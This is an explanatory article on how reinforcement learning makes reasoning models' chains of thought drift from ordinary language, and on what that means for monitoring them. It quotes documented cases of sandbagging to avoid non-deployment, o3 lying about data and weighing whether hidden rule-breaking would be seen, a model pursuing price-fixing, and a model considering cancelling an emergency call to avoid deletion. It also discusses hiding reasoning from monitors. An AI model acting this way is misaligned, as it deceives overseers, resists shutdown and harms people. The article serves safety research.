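# Language drift in AI reasoning: how reinforcement learning changes the words models think in

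## What is a chain of thought, and how does reinforcement learning shape it?

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes for itself before it gives its answer. It can run to many pages of arithmetic, false starts and second attempts, most of which the user never sees. Models that work this way are much better at mathematics and programming than models that answer immediately. They learn to do so largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the successful ones become more likely. This training mostly scores the final result rather than the wording of the reasoning. In some models, the wording has since moved away from the way people use words, a change called language drift. This matters because developers read chains of thought, or have other programs read them, to find out whether a model is making mistakes or cheating.

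Chain-of-thought reasoning began as a prompting technique. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* traces it to 2022, when researchers noticed that models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems if the prompt contained worked examples or just asked the model to think step by step. OpenAI's o1, in 2024, was the first of the "reasoning models", which write out their reasoning without being prompted to. In *What Is Reasoning*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) shows that in OpenAI's downloadable model GPT-OSS, a special marker opens an "analysis" channel, ordinary words follow, and another marker opens the channel for the final answer. Software then hides the first channel from the user. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of thought of their commercial models, so outsiders learn most from models whose weights anyone can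 download.

### Why a model gains by writing things down

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. To produce a token, it runs the text so far through a stack of layers, a process called a forward pass. Each layer transforms the numbers computed by the layer below (the network's activations), and the top layer gives a probability for every token on the list. A program picks a token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the next pass starts from the longer text.

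Nearly all leading models are transformers. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in one pass when each step depends on the one before. A layer can use what the layer below it computed for earlier tokens, but the model can only get a result from a higher layer to a lower one by writing it as a token and reading it on the next pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, therefore describes the chain of thought as working memory.

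Tracking the order of five cups through a long list of swaps is very hard to do at a single glance, but easy if you write down the order after each swap. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. Without a chain of thought, a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only a small class of problems called AC⁰, roughly those that shallow circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve. With T written steps, and internal vectors that grow slowly with the length of the input, it can solve anything that a circuit of T gates can solve. If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer stays inside AC⁰, but if it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can solve the cups problem. The researchers also trained small transformers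 on a mathematical form of the cups problem, on repeated squaring and on evaluating logic circuits. Without a chain of thought, the networks needed many layers or failed, while a few layers were enough with one. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) describes each written token as a kind of recurrent state, which makes up for the loop that a transformer lacks.

These theorems require the text to carry information, but they don't require that a person can understand it. The computer scientist William Merrill told Quanta Magazine that nothing guarantees a chain of thought will be meaningful at all. In principle, a model could use tokens to mean something other than what they mean to people. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because pretraining on human text makes them strongly inclined to use words as people do. If they are right, chains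 of thought are readable because of pretraining, and whether they stay readable depends on what later training rewards.

### What each stage of training rewards

A language model is first pretrained on an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people and much of it from the internet. Pretraining raises the probability that the model gives to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues a document plausibly but has not been trained to follow instructions.

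Supervised fine-tuning also trains the model to predict the next token, but on chosen examples of good answers, so that it learns to reproduce them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations for InstructGPT, an early model of this type, and trained it on some 13,000 prompts (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Developers now also use examples written by models.

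In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge text instead of writing it. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict which answers they preferred, and the language model was then trained to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time, so the signal was noisy, but they were reading English and would presumably have ranked a garbled answer low.

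Outcome-based reinforcement learning scores a model's answers without a human reader. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, for the version with automatic checking. A program checks the answer, and the model earns 10 points if it is correct and nothing otherwise, regardless of the text that came before it. The project used about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with requirements a program can check.

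*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. The company skipped supervised fine-tuning on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to format, chiefly putting the reasoning between the right markers. R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its chains of thought grew steadily longer, although length was not rewarded, and became hard to read, sometimes mixing English and Chinese.

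Korbak and colleagues see outcome-based training as a real break from the earlier stages, in which nearly all the pressure on a model came from text that people had written or evaluated. In outcome-based training, nobody grades the chain of thought. Much like the activations, it changes only through its contribution to the answer.

That freedom varies, however. DeepSeek started training R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero, on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, and a later stage included a reward for harmlessness that covered both the reasoning and the answer. Korbak and colleagues point out that even when only the final answer is rewarded, training it to please a reader could change the reasoning too, because the same weights produce both.

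### The objective, and the brake on it

In its usual form, outcome-based training maximises a quantity that *DéjàQ* (2026), a recent paper on generating training problems, states compactly:

expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reference model is a frozen copy, typically of the model at the start of reinforcement learning. KL is the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets how heavily training penalizes that difference.

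For each possible outcome, KL(P ‖ Q) takes the natural logarithm of its probability under P divided by its probability under Q, then averages these logarithms using P's probabilities as weights. The result is in nats. Suppose the next word in a text can only be "therefore" or "lantern". The reference model gives "lantern" a probability of 1 percent, and the trained model gives it 50 percent. The divergence of the trained model from the reference is 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.99), or about 1.61 nats. The divergence of the reference from the trained model is only about 0.64 nats. Training normally uses the first direction, which heavily penalizes a model for taking up words the reference would hardly ever write.

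The size of the penalty depends on β, which DeepSeek set to 0.001 for R1-Zero. In the objective above, one such switch to "lantern" would then lower the score by less than 0.002 points, while a correct answer adds 1 point. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps, in a run of 10,400 steps. When the reference is updated this way, the penalty slows movement away from the starting point but sets no fixed limit on the total distance.

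Some developers leave the penalty out. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops it as unnecessary, on the ground that a model learning long chains of thought may move far from its starting point anyway. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning with tools, also omits it. The *Tulu 3* experiments kept the penalty and tried values of β up to 0.1. Lowering β let the model move further from its starting point, and average scores across the full set of tests typically fell.

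### How one right answer changes every word in it

The objective states what training should maximise, and an algorithm has to turn it into changes in the probabilities of tokens. Many reasoning models use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network. It has the model answer the same question several times, and compares each answer with the rest of the group:

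advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model answers a question 16 times, as R1-Zero did, and four answers are correct. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so *DAPO* filters such questions out.

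If only one of the 16 is correct, its advantage rises to about +3.87. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which the answers hardly vary. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses this bias and proposals to remove the division. But removing it gives less weight to rare successes on hard questions, and those successes are arguably the most instructive.

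Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. The decisive line of algebra gets +3.87, and so does any odd word next to it. Over many questions, these accidental effects should largely cancel, since a word with no bearing on success will appear in wrong answers too. A word that helps will become more likely, but so may a word that merely tends to accompany what helps, and the reward alone gives no way to tell them apart.

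Two further settings affect how quickly an unusual word can spread. The first is GRPO's limit on each update, called clipping, which gives a token no further credit once its probability has risen by a set proportion. At the common setting of 0.2, a word with a probability of 1 percent gets credit only up to 1.2 percent before the model generates a fresh batch of answers, whereas a word at 90 percent is effectively unrestricted. *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 0.28 to give unlikely tokens more room. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a setting of 10 for R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, which would let the same rare word climb to 11 percent. The second setting is how the algorithm averages over tokens. The original GRPO gives every answer equal weight, so each token in a long answer counts for little. *DAPO* found that this penalised gibberish and repetition in very long answers too weakly,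 so it weights all tokens equally instead.

### Drifted, hidden and unwritten reasoning

Discussions of strange or missing reasoning often confuse three possibilities, illustrated here with invented examples. In language drift, a model still writes out its reasoning, but the wording changes. It might write "lantern" where a person would write "therefore" and carry on with its argument. Hidden encoding, also called steganography, conceals reasoning inside text that looks ordinary. A model might write a few bland sentences about checking the units, with first letters that spell out an intermediate result. Latent reasoning, often called neuralese, stays in the activations, as when a model multiplies 17 by 24 within a forward pass and writes only 408.

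*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) rightly treats illegible, encoded and unwritten reasoning all as ways monitoring can fail, but they present a reader with different problems. Drifted text looks odd, so the reader knows that something needs explaining and can compare many samples to work out what a word like "lantern" means. Encoded text gives no such warning. Latent reasoning isn't written down at all, so an investigator has to examine the model's activations instead.

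Language drift, hidden encoding and latent reasoning also have different causes. Drift can happen without any pressure to conceal, simply because training doesn't reward ordinary usage. Hidden encoding makes most sense when something penalises stating the reasoning openly. Strange vocabulary is therefore poor evidence of concealment, since a model hiding its reasoning would do better to write normally. Every model does some latent reasoning in each forward pass, and the amount can grow as models improve or as designers change the architecture, such as by running the same layers several times before each token.

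### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Legibility is how well a reader, human or machine, can follow a chain of thought. Emmons and colleagues have a language model score it from 0 to 4, based on whether the user could follow the text without help. Reasoning written entirely in a different language from the prompt scores 0. Confused or mistaken reasoning can still score 4 if the user can follow it. They separately score coverage, which is whether the text contains all the steps a person would need to reach the answer. A chain of thought in an unfamiliar language may have perfect coverage once translated.

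Faithfulness is how well the chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer. A legible chain of thought can still be unfaithful, for instance if the model computed its answer in a single pass and then wrote a derivation for it. Emmons and colleagues argue that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can yet fully interpret the internal computation as a process of reasoning. It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning encourages faithfulness. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he thought the chances of this were "not very high".

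Monitorability is a more practical notion. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines it as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of a model's actions, such as whether the model is doing harm. It depends on the monitor as much as on the model. Faithful reasoning in French, for example, is unmonitorable for a monitor that can't read French. The study scores a monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears, so random guessing scores 0.25 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

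A chain of thought can be monitorable even if it leaves out much of the model's underlying computation. In one of the study's tests, the prompt included a warning that the model would not be deployed if it turned out to have advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. The model's reasoning included the words "So choose C to be wrong. Do it," which are enough for a monitor to recognise a deliberate mistake.

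The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term "monitorability" more broadly. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the term covers a system's actions, its outputs and any other available evidence, so a model with an unreadable chain of thought might still be monitorable by other means. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that support monitoring are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses two related quantities, which are easier to track during training, as imperfect proxies for monitorability. The first is how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought, which improves as the base model gets better at predicting text. The second is controllability, or how well a model can shape its chain of thought on request while still solving the task. Reinforcement learning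 can increase controllability.

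## What unusual language has appeared in models' reasoning?

Documented examples range from ordinary switching between English and Chinese to sentences that no outside reader can confidently paraphrase. Most come from a handful of models. For several of those models, the public has seen only passages that a company or its testers chose.

### R1-Zero: two languages and a lot of "wait"

*DeepSeek-R1* attributes R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese to its base model, which had learned from text in many languages, mainly those two. DeepSeek also saw mixing while training R1, particularly when the training prompts were in several languages. Because the reward ignored wording, the model had very little incentive to return to one language after a switch.

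Switching between languages is a weak form of drift. The words keep their dictionary meanings, bilingual people switch in much the same way, and a translation program can make most of the text readable.

Reinforcement learning also changed R1-Zero's English. DeepSeek tracked how often the model wrote "wait" while reflecting on its own work and saw a sudden jump partway through training. In an example DeepSeek highlights, an intermediate version of the model is solving an equation with nested square roots. It squares both sides twice, reaches a fourth-degree polynomial, and then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It goes back to the original equation and starts again. Because "wait" kept its usual meaning, the text was no harder to follow even though the word had become far more common.

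R1 is weaker evidence than R1-Zero of how reinforcement learning alone changes a model's language. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning, the examples R1 was first trained on included chains of thought from R1-Zero that DeepSeek had filtered and human annotators had corrected. DeepSeek then rewarded R1 for keeping to one language.

Garbled output can come from how someone runs a model as well as from what the model has learned. For example, a setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. DeepSeek reports that it lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning because higher values produced incoherent text.

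### The vocabulary of o3

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, wrote much stranger things. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, studied o3's raw chains of thought with OpenAI, and they published the work in September 2025 as *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. "Scheming" here means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. One passage, in which o3 decides to lie about scientific data, became well known for the phrase "synergy customizing illusions". In *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, an essay for general readers, Nicholas Andresen likens the passage to the notes of someone who has had a stroke during a meeting, and calls this sort of language "Thinkish".

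The researchers searched for unusual terms by comparing how often each word occurs in the reasoning with how often it occurs in general web text, then picking out the extreme outliers. A word that accounts for one in a million words on the web and one in a thousand in the reasoning, for example, has a ratio of 1,000. A high ratio doesn't always mean drift, since "integral" would score very high in any collection of calculus solutions. The method is also poor at catching familiar words that have taken on new meanings, because they may not become common enough to stand out.

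OpenAI's o3 used familiar words with new meanings. For OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen of Apollo and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model at successive points in training, from an earlier period of o3's reinforcement learning devoted to capabilities. OpenAI had not yet given the model any safety training, so safety training can't be what first made its language odd.

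Their samples come from late in that stretch. In one test, the instructions forbid the model to use code for intermediate calculations, and the model considers whether anyone would notice if it did so in its hidden analysis channel. It writes, "They can inspect vantage of conversation," where "vantage" seems to mean something like "view" or "record". The same passage has "parted of conversation", presumably for "part of the conversation", and a capitalized "Myself" where a person would write "I" or "my reasoning". Most readers can still work out that the model is weighing the chance of getting caught.

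In another test, the model takes a survey about its preferences after being told that its answers will affect what a later version is allowed to do. The transcript OpenAI published begins in normal English, with a note that there are eight multiple-choice questions to answer. A few lines later, it reads, "This is part of marinade tasks where illusions about memory/affordances." ("Affordances" are the tools and permissions a model has.) This may mean that the scenario is artificial and the promised powers don't exist, but this is a guess, and the meaning of "marinade" is unclear. The next sentence is plain again. Much of o3's published reasoning similarly contains opaque phrases within arguments whose general direction is clear.

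"Watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" are much harder to spot than "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows", because each would look ordinary in the right story. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find them. They found that the model rarely used these words early in the run. As training went on, it used them more, and a growing share of the uses referred to whoever or whatever might be overseeing or scoring the model, rather than to something in the scenario. In a scenario set in a factory, for example, an early checkpoint that mentioned a scoreboard might well mean a display on the factory wall, while a later one would more likely mean the grader. The model's use of "reward" shifted in the same way.

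They associate that second group of words with what they call degenerate reasoning, in which the text breaks down. The division isn't perfectly clean, since "illusions" also appears in otherwise intelligible sentences, such as the one about memory and affordances. But the distinction is sensible because a monitor can notice that a passage has broken down and ask for help, whereas it has no reason to ask if it takes a word like "scoreboard" in its ordinary sense.

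These findings have a narrow base. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked the words across five tests:

- the preference survey, in which the model can give a safety board different answers from its private ones;
- a quiz on which a high score would lead to an unwelcome consequence, such as not being deployed;
- a programming task that is impossible to complete;
- a set of logs that the model has a motive to falsify;
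- a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player may cooperate or betray the other.

The first four tests all raise the question of who might be checking, and the fifth, a game, keeps score, so a model has more occasion to write about watchers in them than in a chemistry problem. The researchers chose the five partly for technical convenience and see no principled reason to average over these in particular. The change over training is still informative because the tests stayed the same, but the absolute rates are weak evidence of how o3 wrote elsewhere.

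### "Redwood", and what testers saw in GPT-5

An odd use of the word "Redwood" links o3 to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes realised it was being tested but credited the test to the wrong organisation, such as the AI safety group Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that this may not be a factual mistake, because in the o3 run "Redwood" seems to have become a label for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. Across the five tests, the model in that run wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", up to about 0.35 times per 1,000 tokens.

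The model used the name loosely, but most uses had something to do with deception, evaluation or alignment. Some appeared when the model was recalling "similar tasks" that it may have made up. People also extend proper names to whole categories, as with "hoover" for vacuum cleaners. The problem is that a reader who knows Redwood Research exists will take the name literally and conclude that the model is confused about who is testing it.

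METR saw a good deal of GPT-5's reasoning before the model's release. It published some excerpts and described part of the language as non-standard. The text was still readable enough for an automated review, described in METR's *Progress Report* (2025), to detect many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. Replying to a question on the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato said on METR's behalf that it had redacted some longer extracts, but that none of the redactions affected its conclusions.

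METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, in November 2025. *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* reports on 81 transcripts with visible reasoning. Thirty came from scenarios that tempt a model into blackmail, leaking or letting someone die, 20 from tests of strategic subversion, and 31 from AI research tasks. METR found several instances of non-standard language, similar to GPT-5's and perhaps fewer, but drew no firm conclusion because the sample was small.

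One of METR's examples concerns a set of 117 programming problems, 76 of which come with a solution in the language Rust. The model considers submitting those solutions without compiling them first, to save time, and writes that some may be invalid because of "banned crates or code illusions". Crates are Rust's packages of reusable code, so a banned crate is an ordinary reason for a solution to be invalid. METR takes "code illusions" to refer to a potentially invalid solution. The rest of the passage has short clauses and missing articles, but a programmer could follow it.

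METR's second example reads like hurried notes. In that scenario, an executive called Kyle is about to delete the model but is trapped in a life-threatening situation, and the model could cancel the emergency call. It writes "if Kyle incapacitated perhaps wipe stops" and then "But cannot let harm." It did not cancel the call in any of its ten runs. The model drops words, but those that remain have their normal meanings, so a monitor can see what it considered. Compression of this kind is much easier to understand than o3's "marinade", though the two are easily grouped together.

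Two successive OpenAI models use the word "illusions" unusually often, which is probably not a coincidence. OpenAI could have trained the later model on text from the earlier one, or trained both on tasks that encourage the word's use. It has not published enough about its training to show which.

A later OpenAI programming model revived the mixing of languages. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex (a system card is the safety report that accompanies a model's release) gives measurements that Apollo made on a nearly final version:

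| Model | Reasoning tokens in non-Latin script |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% |
| GPT-5.2 (a version called Robin Alpha) | 0.012% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% |

In a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens, that amounts to about 55 tokens for GPT-5.3-Codex and one or two for GPT-5. Apollo reports that the foreign words often made sense as substitutes for the English ones, and that they became more frequent when the reasoning degraded into repetitive loops. The sensible substitutions resemble R1-Zero's behaviour, but the increase during loops suggests that some of the switching is a symptom of breakdown.

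The count misses French and Spanish words, because they use the Latin alphabet, and English words used oddly, such as "vantage" and "marinade". It does show that drift doesn't always increase from one model to the next. GPT-5.2 scored slightly lower than GPT-5, and the large increase came after that.

### Claude's reasoning, and "Claudish"

Anthropic describes its own models' reasoning in milder terms. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, Anthropic (2026) calls the reasoning text somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon and difficult language. The comparison is with earlier Claude models, so it doesn't show how the text compares with o3's.

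The card's quotations from outside testing show that a capable model in June 2026 still wrote down its reasons for misbehaving in clear English, at least some of the time. Andon Labs, a company that has models run simulated businesses, reported that Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then pursued it anyway as "market stabilization". The model also wrote that it could skip paying a customer "since customers are part of the simulation anyway".

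Graders sometimes saw Claude's reasoning during training, which makes its clear English weaker evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects several such incidents ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). In the most recent, a technical error exposed about 8 percent of the chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic was training Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A grader that sees the reasoning may end up rewarding reasoning that looks good. This could have helped keep Claude's reasoning readable, though nobody has shown that it did, and exposing 8 percent may have had very little effect.

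Users, meanwhile, were complaining about Claude's finished answers. By mid-2026 they were calling its style "Claudish", a name that slhck.info (2026), a personal blog, tentatively credits to Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton. The blog's examples include "it does not survive contact with the source data" and "the prior runs the other way". In a July 2026 Reddit post that drew more than 700 upvotes, quoted in mcp.directory's *Stop Claude from inventing jargon*, a user complained about dense sentences, "made-up compound words", and concepts that Claude invented without defining and then built into specifications and plans. In August the newsletter The Daily Claude (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5's prose was the top complaint on two Reddit forums, and that Anthropic had released a "Concise" output style the same day.

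Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, built a translator for Claudish that received over a million views on the social network X. The university explains in its *Q and A with the Experts* that the terms exist in software engineering and other technical fields, but Claude is distinctive in how often it uses them, how it combines them and how tightly it packs them together. Anthropic describes the reasoning text similarly.

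This resemblance has led some people to suspect that Claudish is reasoning that has leaked into answers. The blogger at slhck.info writes that it is almost as if reasoning tokens had spilled over to the user's side of the conversation, and assumes that reinforcement learning is involved. The idea is plausible because the same weights produce both reasoning and answers, but nobody has publicly tested it against Claude's raw reasoning. A simpler possibility is that a model trained heavily on programming tasks picks up programmers' shorthand and uses it everywhere. Complaints on Reddit are also a better measure of users' annoyance than of the model's language, and they increase with the number of users. Claudish is therefore worth investigating in the study of chains of thought, but it doesn't show that the reasoning itself has drifted.

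### Models that stay in ordinary English

Much of models' reasoning is in plain language, though it attracts less attention than odd words like "marinade". Some people who have read a lot of reasoning from downloadable models, including DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi models, describe nearly all of it as close to normal English and regard o3 as the outlier. If they are right, extensive outcome-based training does not necessarily produce a private vocabulary.

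These are informal impressions, and there is also evidence against them. Arun Jose's study of 14 models found illegible passages in reasoning from DeepSeek and Qwen models. Some readers have questioned those passages because a badly configured server can make a model produce strings of unrelated words, in its answers as well as its reasoning. Jose still found illegible reasoning after trying to rule out some of the providers suspected of this problem.

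Finding more readable models won't explain why their reasoning is readable. R1 writes clearly after its developer took deliberate steps to make it do so. For many other models, the developer has not said whether it selected readable examples, rewarded readability or did nothing. Their legible chains of thought might mean that reinforcement learning didn't change the language, or that the developer corrected the changes. Similarly, o3's strange language might be the usual result of training without such measures, or it might be peculiar to one company's methods. The readable models do show that a model can perform well while reasoning in ordinary English.

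### How the samples reach the public

Nearly all the well-known passages were chosen for a purpose. Researchers looking for unusual terminology publish examples of it, and a phrase like "synergy customizing illusions" spreads more widely than pages of competent algebra. DeepSeek instead chose a charming, readable passage, R1-Zero's "aha moment", to show what it calls the power and beauty of reinforcement learning. That sample gives no sign that the model had a readability problem.

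Tests for misconduct introduce another bias. METR used a program based on GPT-5 to search many of the Codex-Max transcripts for signs of deliberate underperformance. The program flagged seven, which METR checked by hand and found to be false alarms. The program had caught 79 percent of an earlier set of artificial examples. Such a search finds incriminating text that the program can understand, so the excerpts tend to be legible, and reasoning too strange for the program to interpret is more likely to go unread.

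Even testers have limited access. METR worked on Codex-Max under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on private material. METR also relied on OpenAI's unverified assurance that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. The 81 transcripts were a small sample, and METR hopes to examine the reasoning from all its main evaluations in future.

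Counts over whole sets of transcripts are more trustworthy than excerpts, because excerpts are chosen by someone. Apollo's figures for non-Latin script and OpenAI's tallies of "watchers" and "Redwood" are counts of this kind. They still depend on which tests were run, and both come from tests designed to provoke deception or sabotage. A model may write quite differently when a user asks it to fix a spreadsheet, and only the companies that run these models have the raw reasoning from millions of such requests.

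## Do the strange words do any work?

If a model needs its odd words to solve problems, training it to write plain English will make it worse at solving them. If it doesn't need them, its developer can clean up the language with little loss of accuracy. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the odd words, which an experimenter could in principle tell apart by translating, deleting or replacing the words and measuring how the model's accuracy changes.

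### The rival explanations

Of the possible explanations for the strange words, a private language worries safety researchers most. Outcome-based training favours whatever helps the model succeed, so a familiar word could take on a more useful meaning, and enough of these changes would produce a language that only the model can use. If this has happened, the model should use its words consistently, and each token should carry more reasoning than it would in English. Anyone who worked out the meanings could translate the text into longer, ordinary English, and the model should be able to continue reasoning from the translation.

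A word can also help without meaning anything, by putting the network into a useful state. Every token a model writes feeds into its later forward passes, so a word that often came before careful algebra in training could make careful algebra more likely. A stretch of nonsense might also help a stuck model by putting more tokens between its failed attempts and the next one.

The strange words may instead simply take up space. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 New York University finding, by William Merrill and others, that meaningless filler tokens such as dots can help a model compute. Each extra token gives the network more room to calculate before it answers. But filler is a poor substitute for real reasoning steps. If a model writes the same dots whatever it has computed, the dots can't carry a result from a high layer back to a low one, which is the main benefit of writing steps down.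 They only make room for calculations that can run in parallel.

A fourth explanation is that models imitate human shorthand. People working on scrap paper drop articles and abbreviate names, and some of their notes end up in pretraining data. A model imitating these notes would make the same kinds of mistakes and wouldn't necessarily save any tokens.

The odd words may also be leftovers. The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* uses "vestigial reasoning" for patterns that accompanied high reward in training but serve no purpose for the model. Its example is a model that approves or denies loan applications, where the best strategy might be to approve every Canadian and deny every American. Before the model learns this, some of its decisions earn the reward by luck. Suppose several lucky approvals followed a remark about the applicant's steady income. Training would reinforce the remark along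 with the approval, and the model might keep making it long after it had learned to decide by nationality alone. Meta saw something similar with its Code World Model. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer early in training, but it could increase later, after some attempts that contained it succeeded.

Finally, the strange words may just be garbled output from a model that is stuck in a loop or being run incorrectly. If so, they should vary with the server and its settings, appear in answers as well as reasoning, and coincide with more mistakes.

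The table shows what each explanation predicts for accuracy, supposing that the edit itself doesn't throw the model off.

| Explanation | Translate into plain English | Delete | Replace with unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private language | Little change | Falls | Falls |
| Trigger for a useful state | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Filler | Little change | Falls | Little change |
| Shorthand | Little change | Falls | Falls |
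| Leftovers | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Breakdown | Little change or a rise | Little change or a rise | Little change |

More than one explanation can hold for the same model, and a word's role can change during training. For example, a leftover word might later become useful, and training would then reinforce it for that reason.

### A large drop in accuracy

Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) reports the best-known experiment on this question, which covered 14 models. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. Claude models' reasoning was noticeably more legible. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to be less legible. Reasoning also became less legible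 as questions got harder.

For the R1 results, Jose used 100 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and made them harder by removing the multiple-choice options. R1 answered each question three times. OpenAI's GPT-4o then graded the legibility of the reasoning, with higher scores for less legible text. R1 averaged 4.30, R1-Zero 4.59 and QwQ 3.78.

To test whether the illegible text was useful, Jose cut off chains of thought at a set threshold of illegibility and had the models answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53 percent. He concluded that the illegible portions probably contribute to performance, and suggested hidden encoding, vestigial tokens and accidents of training as possible reasons for them. In forum discussions he leaned towards a version of the vestigial explanation in which the tokens aren't part of the reasoning, but the model has come to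 depend on them slightly.

Jose also generated 100 attempts at each of 100 questions and checked whether the more legible ones were more often right. Overall, there was very little correlation between legibility and accuracy. Accuracy did rise or fall with legibility on many individual questions, but some out of 100 would show a pattern by chance. If the illegible text contained essential reasoning that the model couldn't do in English, the legible attempts should have failed more often.

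### The trouble with the server

Anyone can download R1, and several companies run it for customers. Jose's requests went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to these companies, and were handled by Targon. A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist had used R1 extensively and nearly always found its reasoning fluent, and suspected Targon had set the model up badly.

In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code on the same questions with a different host, Novita. Nothing scored above 5 for illegibility, and the three chains of thought that scored 5 were readable, if repetitive and heavy with chemical notation. R1 also got more questions right:

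| Host | Average illegibility | Correct | Partially correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose's data) | 4.3 | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
| Novita | 2.3 | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

The gap was widest where Jose's R1 had been hardest to read. On questions with an average illegibility of 7 or more, Targon's R1 was wrong 78 percent of the time and Novita's 48 percent. Both hosts apparently stored the model's numbers in the same compressed 8-bit format, so compression alone doesn't explain the difference. DeepSeek no longer offers R1, so there is no official version to compare with, but the more accurate copy seems more likely to be faithful to the original.

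Jose accepted nostalgebraist's criticism that bad setups had contaminated his results, and agreed that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He had relied on OpenRouter's labels to choose hosts, when he should have tested how well each host's R1 performed. He also remembered that lower temperatures reduced the garbling, and said the grader had sometimes marked text as illegible when it was only hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes similar trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and using language models to detect it.

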